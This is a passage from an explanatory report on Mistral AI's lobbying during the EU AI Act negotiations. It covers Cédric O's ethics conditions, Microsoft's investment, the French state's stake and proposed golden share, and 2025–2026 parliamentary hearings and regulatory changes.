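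Corporate Europe Observatory was therefore right that HATVP had barred O from lobbying his former colleagues in government. The ban covered Le Maire and Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne, who had both been ministers with O. It also covered Barrot, who joined the government only after O had left, because he ran the digital portfolio and O was barred from approaching that ministry. But the opinion does not mention the president or the European Commission, so O was free to talk to Macron and to lobby in Brussels. It also placed no restriction on Mensch, who could take an argument to a minister that O had helped him prepare.

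O's seat on the committee is harder to judge. On a strict reading of HATVP's conditions, a former minister who advises the government on AI while owning part of an AI company is doing what HATVP wanted to prevent. O could reply that the conditions apply to approaches he makes in his private business, and that here the government approached him. HATVP does not appear to have published a view on this.

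The same group's other claim, that HATVP had forbidden O to own shares in technology companies, is wrong. The 2022 opinion ruled out stakes in companies he had dealt with as a minister in ways listed in the criminal code, and in companies closely tied to them. Mistral did not exist at the time. For the rest of the digital sector, HATVP called for particular caution and suggested that O consult it before taking on a client or buying a stake.

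Atos was different because O's office had helped decide on its subsidies. In 2021 the state gave the company money for quantum computing, 5G networks and cloud services. O's secretariat made proposals and gave opinions on this funding, and his staff represented the economy ministry in meetings between ministries. When he asked to join the Atos board, HATVP refused. Its *Délibération n° 2022-407 du 2 novembre 2022* (2022) found a "substantial risk" of the criminal offence and did not go on to consider the ethical questions.

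None of this amounts to the warning against "any other technology company" that Morin-Desailly had described. The Sénat's shorter official summary (2023) records her saying only that HATVP had opposed the Atos job, which is accurate. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2023-244 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023) had cleared O to join the board of Artefact, a digital consultancy, six weeks before she spoke. Its *Délibération n° 2023-243 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023), issued the same day, let him advise a private college that teaches digital skills. Both approvals came with limits on lobbying.

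### Whether O should have declared Mistral

Morin-Desailly's more serious allegation was that O had never told HATVP about Mistral. None of HATVP's published opinions on him appears to concern the company, which is consistent with her claim. Whether he broke a rule depends on how one classifies his role.

O held his Mistral shares through Nopeunteo, his consulting company. If Mistral was simply one of Nopeunteo's clients and investments, the opinion of June 2022 already covered it, and HATVP had only suggested that he check first. But the same opinion required a fresh application for any new professional activity, and co-founding a company looks like one. He did apply to HATVP before joining the Artefact board, apparently a smaller commitment than helping to start Mistral and running its public affairs. Based on the published texts, it is reasonable to argue either way about whether he had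 to apply for Mistral.

The HATVP confirmed on 4 June 2024 that it had opened a file on Cédric O, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024). Opening a file is not a finding against him, and no outcome seems to have become public.

Meanwhile, O continued to receive approvals. In July, HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-187 du 9 juillet 2024* (2024) cleared him for the board of the digital services company Solocal. In September, HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024) allowed him to run a new education company and own 49.5 per cent of it. These decisions give his defenders little support, because each opinion applies only to the job described in the application. But they do confirm that he could own a large part of a technology company if he had not dealt with it in office.

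### Microsoft's €15 million

In late February 2024, a few weeks after Barrot gave up the digital brief, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft would invest €15 million, and Mistral would train and distribute its models on Microsoft's servers. The sum was small compared with what Mistral had already raised and with the $13 billion Microsoft had put into OpenAI. But Mistral had asked for lighter rules so that Europe could compete with companies like Microsoft, and Jacobin concluded that the deal had undercut Mistral's David-and-Goliath story.

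In a comment reposted on the Nexa mailing list, the technology journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether Mistral had been negotiating the deal while the AI Act was still under discussion. He thought it unrealistic that the two companies had settled such a partnership in less than a month. If they had been negotiating during the talks on the Act, he wrote, the affair might be "a masterclass in astroturfing", meaning lobbying that hides who benefits from it. He added that people involved in the Act had noticed the large American companies going quiet on general-purpose models near the end of the talks, since Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them.

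The French finance ministry denied knowing about the deal in advance. Corporate Europe Observatory repeated Bertuzzi's question about the timing but offered no evidence that ministers knew. If the denial is true, the government did not knowingly help Microsoft, but the denial is still awkward for Barrot's argument in the Senate. He had presented support for European AI as a way to escape the dominance of American companies, and by the ministry's own account the government did not know that France's best-known AI company was about to take one of them as a partner and shareholder.

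In June, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had said the investment talks took "some months of work". If they began two months before the announcement, they started in late December, after the political deal on the Act but before France gave up its resistance in the Council; three months would mean late November, with the hardest bargaining still to come. Either way, Mistral was talking to Microsoft while the text was still in dispute and while publicly presenting itself as Europe's answer to Big Tech.

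This does not mean that Mistral was lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. O had helped organise the companies' open letter in June 2023, eight months before the announcement, and Mensch was making his argument by early October. Mistral also had its own reason to oppose rules on powerful models, because it planned to build such models. The American companies may have stayed silent simply because they saw that someone else was making their case, which would require no agreement with Mistral. The evidence supports the narrower complaint that officials and legislators were weighing the claims of a "European champion" without knowing about a negotiation relevant to those claims.

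Green members of the European Parliament asked Breton and his fellow commissioner Margrethe Vestager to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft, in breach of the rules on lobbying transparency and conflicts of interest. No published answer has come to light. The Commission also said that it would look at the partnership under competition law, but no result is known. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened a case and closed it in May 2024 after deciding that the deal did not warrant an investigation under the merger rules, BTW Media reports. Merger rules concern who controls a company, so the British decision does not show whom Mistral was lobbying for.

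### The campaign groups' evidence of access

On 12 March 2024, the day before the European Parliament's final vote on the Act, three groups published their research on the lobbying: Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels, Observatoire des multinationales in France and LobbyControl in Germany. In their joint press release, the groups described technology companies' access as "privileged and disproportionate" (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2024). Olivier Petitjean, who coordinates the French group, said that the AI industry had dominated the debate in France and Germany.

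The groups' best-known figure is that 78 per cent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI were with corporate interests. The press release misstates this as 78 per cent of the officials having met industry. An earlier article by Bram Vranken in Social Europe, which covered only part of the year, gave 86 per cent. The imbalance is large on either figure, but the 78 per cent covers every company that met the Commission about AI, including Google. It also doesn't measure what the meetings led to, and it leaves out the French government.

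The evidence on individual companies is more useful, though it is much better for Germany than for France. The groups had a dated count of Aleph Alpha's meetings with ministers and the company's own lobbying papers. For Mistral, Corporate Europe Observatory relied on a few contacts and on O's career, and had no comparable list of meetings with French ministers.

Mistral's contacts with the Commission continued after the political deal. The company met a Commission official on 1 March 2024, within days of the Microsoft announcement. *Meeting between Werner Stengg and Mistral AI on the AI Act* records Lora Verheecke's successful request for documents about the meeting.

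All this shows that Mistral had unusual access. Few companies with 22 employees dine with the president or hold two seats on a national advisory committee. The government could fairly answer that France had very few companies building large language models, and that any minister writing AI policy would want to hear from them. That explains why the government consulted Mistral, but not why it gave seats to both Mensch and O.

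### The claim that Mistral "tipped the scales"

Corporate Europe Observatory went further, arguing that although American companies had lobbied hardest, Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales" by using France and Germany to weaken the duties on developers. This argument is right only if Mistral changed what France asked for and France then changed the law.

The case for the first step rests on access, timing and the similarity between Mensch's arguments and the French, German and Italian paper of November 2023. Barrot's speeches of the previous spring and Germany's parallel position count against it. Mistral could still have had considerable influence, because Barrot's general sympathies in the spring did not commit him to keeping binding rules for models out of the Act. Something moved the government to that position, and Mistral's lobbying is a plausible explanation, as are Le Maire's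 economy ministry, the German government and the fear of missing another wave of technology.

The second step also has a problem, because France lost on its main demand. The press release said that the Act "largely exempted" general-purpose AI and required only a few transparency obligations. It omitted the extra duties on the most powerful models, which the group's longer article does mention. The rules for ordinary models did drop Parliament's broader duties, as the French and German governments had wanted, but Parliament and Spain had been discussing a lighter regime before the November paper.

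The groups' evidence for Germany seems stronger. Aleph Alpha's papers matched what German ministers said in public, which shows that the company's request reached the people who acted on it, though it does not prove that the company gave them the idea. Corporate Europe Observatory cited no such papers for France. The closest evidence it had was the tweet by the founder of Dust, a different company.

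## State support for Mistral and the reopened dispute, mid-2024 to December 2026

### Shareholder and customer

By the summer of 2026 the French state owned part of Mistral, bought its products and promoted it abroad. The state held its shares through Bpifrance, which had joined Mistral's early funding rounds. Bpifrance owned 2 per cent of the company, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (2026), the final report of the inquiry into France's digital dependence. Mensch had told the inquiry on 12 May that Mistral was worth €12 billion, which put the public stake at about €240 million. In September Mistral raised another €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion. If Bpifrance still held 2 per cent, its shares were then worth more than €400 million.

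The state was also becoming a large customer. In testimony under oath, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), Mensch estimated from memory that public bodies in all countries provided 20 per cent of Mistral's software revenue, and French ones 10 per cent. He said that Luxembourg used Mistral throughout its central administration and that France had nothing on that scale. Mistral's public-sector work in France was mostly with the armed forces and, in the regions, with the Caisse des dépôts, a state-owned financial institution. The government has since planned a much larger project, a chatbot built on Mistral's models for a million civil servants.

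In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to the most powerful models of the American company Anthropic for two weeks. The inquiry's rapporteur, the Green deputy Cyrielle Chatelain, observed that the French government dropped Palantir, the American firm whose data-analysis software the domestic intelligence service had used since 2015, only after this scandal. The prime minister announced on 16 June that a French company, ChapsVision, would replace Palantir.

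Barrot had argued in 2023 that it was unthinkable to depend on AI tools controlled from outside Europe. At the time this was a prediction that some of his critics could reasonably call alarmist, but that was much harder after the cut-off in June 2026. The cut-off helps explain why politicians who distrusted Mistral's lobbying still wanted the company to survive, though it has no bearing on whether the AI Act should regulate models.

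When asked at the hearing what limits Mistral sets on military use, Mensch answered that a company has no democratic legitimacy to tell the armed forces what they may do with its technology. Mistral explains how reliable its tools are, and the army decides. He proposed the same division of labour in 2023, when he wanted the law to make application builders responsible for safety. It is easier to defend when the customer is an army that answers to an elected government than when anyone can download the model.

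### The golden share

The inquiry's report, which its members debated behind closed doors on 8 July 2026, proposed that the state take "golden shares" in Mistral and ChapsVision. A golden share gives a government special rights regardless of how much of the company it owns. In France, the state can use these rights to stop an investor from crossing set levels of ownership or voting rights and to oppose the sale of strategic assets. It also receives more information than other shareholders and appoints a non-voting board member.

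France already screens foreign takeovers. The Assemblée nationale's inquiry considered the screening too weak, because it does not cover other decisions about how a company uses its strategic assets, and because the state loses its leverage once a purchase has gone through. A golden share would let Mistral accept foreign money without giving foreign investors control. This matters because Mistral has trouble finding large enough European investors. Mensch testified that American venture funds held less than 30 per cent of Mistral and that he would have been delighted to take European ones, "but there weren't any".

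The law does not yet allow this. A 2014 government order, amended in 2019, covers companies in the state's main shareholding portfolio and listed companies in which Bpifrance held at least 5 per cent on 1 January 2018. Mistral did not exist then and is not listed. Chatelain wanted parliament to remove the date and the listing requirement but keep the 5 per cent threshold, which Bpifrance could reach by buying shares in later funding rounds.

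She described the cost as under control, which was more convincing in July than two months later. At a valuation of €21 billion, another 3 per cent of Mistral costs about €630 million. Bpifrance's 95 holdings in unlisted digital companies were worth €1,374 million in total, according to the same report. The bank plans to put €10 billion into AI between 2026 and 2030, so it could probably find the money, but the purchase would concentrate a lot of public capital in one company.

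Chatelain's justification for the golden share is also a little circular. The report says Mistral and ChapsVision became strategic within months "because the state granted them strategic contracts". On this reasoning, the state needs special powers over Mistral partly because it has chosen to rely on Mistral. The report adds that both companies' growth depends largely on public orders. This seems exaggerated for Mistral, at least on Mensch's figures, which attribute 80 per cent of its software revenue to private customers.

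At the committee's closing meeting, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 47* (2026), Chatelain called the two companies "essential partners" of the state. She complained more broadly that France had spent a decade supporting digital start-ups without asking for anything in return. She proposed that companies repay start-up subsidies and research tax credits if they sell themselves to a non-European buyer.

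One of Chatelain's examples was Sorare, a French online game built around digital cards of footballers. She told O at his hearing that the state had devoted an article of its 2024 digital law to Sorare, and that the company was now in liquidation. Barrot had presented the bill as digital minister and steered it through its first readings in 2023, but he moved to European affairs before parliament gave it final approval. O denied that the state had favoured Sorare, and spoke instead of a fall in its valuation. He said that nine start-ups in ten fail and that the state should not choose between them. If Chatelain was right about the article, the French government had already shaped a bill with one start-up in mind while Barrot was digital minister, though the case does not concern Mistral.

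### Barrot as foreign minister

Barrot no longer ran digital policy when these ties deepened. He remained foreign minister through the 2025 changes of government. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 46* (2026) lists Anne Le Hénanff as the minister responsible for AI and digital affairs in May 2026.

Barrot returned to the subject of digital rules in January 2025, when Elon Musk was using his platform X to intervene in European politics. He told the radio station France Inter that the European Commission should apply the EU's laws on online platforms with the greatest firmness or, if it would not, give member states back the power to act. He was talking about social media, not AI models, so the remark does not contradict France's position of November 2023, but it suggests that he had no general dislike of European regulation. Like his sovereignty argument of 2023, it was aimed at foreign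 companies with power over French public life.

### Cédric O under oath

O testified on 13 May 2026, the day after Mensch. He had left his advisory role at Mistral more than two years earlier and was running a company of about thirty people that sells educational AI products directly to parents. Chatelain asked whether his views on regulation had shifted when he moved from government to Mistral, noting that people speak somewhat differently for a state and for a company. He replied that they had not changed "one iota" and offered to send her quotations to prove it.

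His call in 2022 for "more regulation" can be reconciled with his views on AI in 2026, though it looks like evidence against him. As minister he had concluded the negotiations on the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's main laws on online platforms, which put the heaviest duties on the platforms with the most users. He still considered both laws excellent. He told the Assemblée nationale's inquiry that he would also accept very strong obligations for AI companies that worked in a risky field or had enough users to shape a market. He objected to regulating a technology for its power.

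His emphasis changed, so "one iota" is too strong, though the principle he defends may well be an old one. In 2022 he was willing for Europe to regulate more than America did. In 2026 he called the AI Act broadly satisfactory, but complained that fear of risk dictates Europe's whole approach to innovation. He said nobody would have built aeroplanes if the aviation rules had come first.

O's dates are harder to defend. He said the provisions he had publicly criticised entered the AI Act in September 2023. The Council's position of December 2022 already had a section on general-purpose AI, although it left the details for later. On 14 June 2023 Parliament voted for duties on the developers of foundation models, and at the end of that month O helped launch the open letter against Parliament's text. He was therefore campaigning against the rules about two months before the date he gave for them.

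The most charitable reading is that he meant the computing threshold, which did emerge from the negotiations that autumn. But he also told the inquiry that regulators had begun to target the technology itself after "Elon Musk's letter", apparently the call for a pause in AI training that Musk signed in March 2023. That fits a change in the spring much better than one in September. The mistake matters because it makes the period in which he lobbied on these clauses seem shorter than it was, though he may have misremembered events from three years before.

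O also misdescribed what the law requires. He said a developer has to "request an authorisation" once the training of a language model passes a certain level of computing power. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission rejects its arguments, extra duties apply, but the developer does not need permission to train or release the model. The difference is large for a start-up because an authorisation requirement would let officials stop a product before launch.

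Chatelain asked which articles of the Act caused problems. O could not remember, and spoke of paperwork and lawyers. He said, as an example, that a weather service that needs a powerful model to study clouds should not face rules meant for something dangerous. The threshold applies only to general-purpose models, so it would not normally cover a model that only forecasts the weather.

He had a stronger point when he said, correctly, that the threshold ignores the size of the company. He expected powerful models to become easier to train, which would bring smaller developers under the rules. Whether this is a fault depends on what the rules are for. A law against market dominance should consider the number of users, as the platform laws do. If the worry is that a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, a developer with ten employees can do as much harm as one with ten thousand. O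 did not address that case. He borrowed the engineer Luc Julia's comparison that the law does not regulate hammers but forbids hitting people with them, to which Chatelain replied that a hammer does not decide where to strike.

O then raised the possibility that nobody could have founded Mistral after the AI Act, but his own earlier testimony counts against this. He had told the deputies that the AI scientist Yann Le Cun had just created a French start-up and raised €1 billion within weeks "on a simple idea". He had also insisted that money was Europe's main problem and would remain a problem even if everything else were favourable. One well-known founder's success does not prove that the Act is harmless to unknown founders. But if finance is the main obstacle, the lighter rules that Mistral sought in 2023 mattered less to French AI than its supporters claimed.

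### Strict rules for children's AI

O argued against his own commercial interest on one point. The EU was about to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including some used in education, and he told the inquiry that he regretted it. He said the rules were not good for his business, but that it was normal for them to apply to anyone who gives children AI tools. He wanted them to be stricter in some high-risk sectors, including his own.

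This is probably the best evidence in the hearing that O believes in the distinction between uses and technology. If he simply opposed any rules that cost him money, he would have welcomed the delay. The evidence is limited, because strict rules can also protect an established company from newcomers, and he risked little by supporting them in front of a parliamentary inquiry. It also doesn't show what motivated him in 2023, when his interest and his principle supported the same position. When the chairman asked him at the start of the hearing to declare any relevant interests, O mentioned that he had co-founded Mistral but did not say whether he still owned shares in it, and nobody asked.

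### The code of practice and the call for delay

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. A month earlier, the Commission had published a code of practice explaining how developers can meet them, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Mistral signed the code, but Meta refused. This code accompanied binding duties, whereas in November 2023 France had wanted a code to replace them.

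Days before the code appeared, Mensch and the heads of more than forty other European companies asked the Commission to suspend the Act's main obligations, including those on general-purpose models, for two years. A company can properly follow a rule while asking for its suspension, and signing the code also made it easier for Mistral to prove that it complied with the Act. But Mensch had called the final Act "perfectly manageable" for Mistral, so it is fair to ask why the company needed two more years.

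He testified in 2026 that the AI Act, the GDPR and copyright law all deal with much the same data in slightly different terms, and that each of the 27 member states has its own authority to apply them. Five of Mistral's roughly 1,000 employees handled compliance. He called this tiresome but feasible, and was more worried about founders of new companies who look at the rules and leave for the United States. He had no figures for how many do. Chatelain told O the next day that the inquiry had looked for economic studies of what the GDPR costs businesses and that no one had been able to supply any.

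The drafting of the code caused a separate dispute over lobbying. In an April 2025 report, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that the Commission had given model developers their own workshops with the experts writing the code, while civil society groups had far less opportunity to speak. The Commission could answer that a code for model developers needs their technical knowledge. The complaint resembles the one about France's generative AI committee, but it was mainly about the large American companies, and it concerned access more than any proven effect on the text.

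### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws that would delay the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems and loosen parts of the GDPR. By the time O testified, he and Chatelain were both treating the high-risk delay as settled. It gave the companies that had asked for a pause much of what they wanted for high-risk uses. The duties on developers of general-purpose models, the rules Mistral had fought hardest in 2023, stayed largely as they were.

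The delay also reverses what Mistral had argued for, because the omnibus postponed the rules on risky uses and kept the rules on models. O objected, in line with his earlier arguments. Mensch did not raise the high-risk delay at his hearing, and the companies' letter of July 2025 had asked for one.

The Assemblée nationale's final report calls the omnibus a retreat that satisfies Big Tech. Chatelain told the closing meeting that Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft had spent €35 million on EU lobbying in 2025, employed 210 declared lobbyists and obtained 265 meetings with the Commission. Mensch had also argued that new rules favour companies that can afford to influence how officials apply them, and that the Americans have many more lobbyists in Brussels than Mistral does. He is right about the number of lobbyists, but that count leaves out the help a small company can get from its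 own government.

### Deputies question the HATVP

O's move to Mistral had come up again in parliament three months before he testified. On 18 February 2026 the National Assembly's law committee heard Jean Maïa, whom the president wanted to reappoint as head of the HATVP. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2026) records that the deputy Philippe Latombe asked him about decisions that had looked too permissive. Latombe cited a former digital minister who became a shareholder and adviser of a well-known French AI company and lobbied the European institutions for it. He did not name O, but the description fits nobody else. Latombe sits with the centrist group that includes Barrot's own party, so his question was not simply an opposition attack. He also chaired the inquiry that later heard O and Mensch.

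Maïa said that the HATVP forbids fewer than 10 per cent of the moves it reviews and approves about 75 per cent with conditions. He saw the case as raising the question of whether the authority could enforce those conditions. To do so, it had adopted a new inspection plan and set up a small unit to search public sources for breaches. He declined to say whether the law was too lenient.

His answer did not address much of the problem Latombe had described. Better inspection might reveal a forbidden meeting in Paris, but the 2022 conditions had left O free to lobby in Brussels.

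Agnès Roblot Troizier, a law professor nominated to the authority's board, faced the same question that morning. She refused to judge a file she had not seen, but thought the HATVP had struck a fairly satisfactory balance. She argued that overly strict rules may discourage people from taking public office where expertise is rare. O illustrates the dilemma, since few people in France knew both AI start-ups and how government works. Andy Kerbrat, of the left-wing party La France insoumise, also cited the minister who had joined an AI company and asked her how she would deter such moves.

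Maïa promised a review of twelve years of transparency law by the spring, to help parliament decide on changes. He wanted the HATVP to be able to fine officials who fail to file their declarations, instead of referring them to overloaded prosecutors. He also warned that the authority was short of staff. He had asked for six new posts for 2026 and received none. The committee endorsed him by 31 votes to none, with eight blank or spoiled ballots. Neither the inspection plan nor the proposed fines would extend a former minister's lobbying ban to the EU institutions.

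### "We are not a personal project of Macron"

By November 2026, Mistral's closeness to President Macron had become a commercial risk. The far-right leader Marine Le Pen was leading the polls for the April 2027 election to choose his successor. At a technology conference in California on 17 November, an interviewer called the company "sort of a personal project of Macron's" and asked what would happen to it if she won. "We are not a personal project of Macron," Mensch replied, according to *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (2026), an AFP report carried by eNCA. He said the company had grown quickly in a country where Macron happened to be president.

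He said Macron had been "very helpful", in the way that the American president promotes American technology around the world. This is a reasonable defence of a head of state who advertises a national company, but it does not address the complaint of 2023, which was about influence over a law.

Mensch expected European support to continue whoever won, because politicians of every kind now understood how much AI matters. The inquiry gives him some grounds for confidence. Its Green rapporteur and centrist chairman, both sharp critics of the government's digital policy, had wanted to tie Mistral more closely to the state. Chatelain had told O that she was delighted the AI Act had not stopped the company from doing so well.

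Support for Mistral did not extend to every project it was involved in. Arnaud Saint-Martin, a deputy from La France insoumise, had questioned Mensch in May about Campus IA, a huge data centre planned in his constituency east of Paris. The project would take about 100 hectares of farmland, and it had funding from an Abu Dhabi fund and a partnership with the American chipmaker Nvidia. Saint-Martin asked what was sovereign about such a project. Mensch answered that Mistral had a very small stake and that France had no pension funds able to pay for such a site.

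He also told the conference that Mistral was preparing to sell shares on a stock exchange, probably in Europe, though not in 2026. A listing would let investors sell their stakes without the company being sold to an American rival. It would also remove one of the legal obstacles to a golden share.
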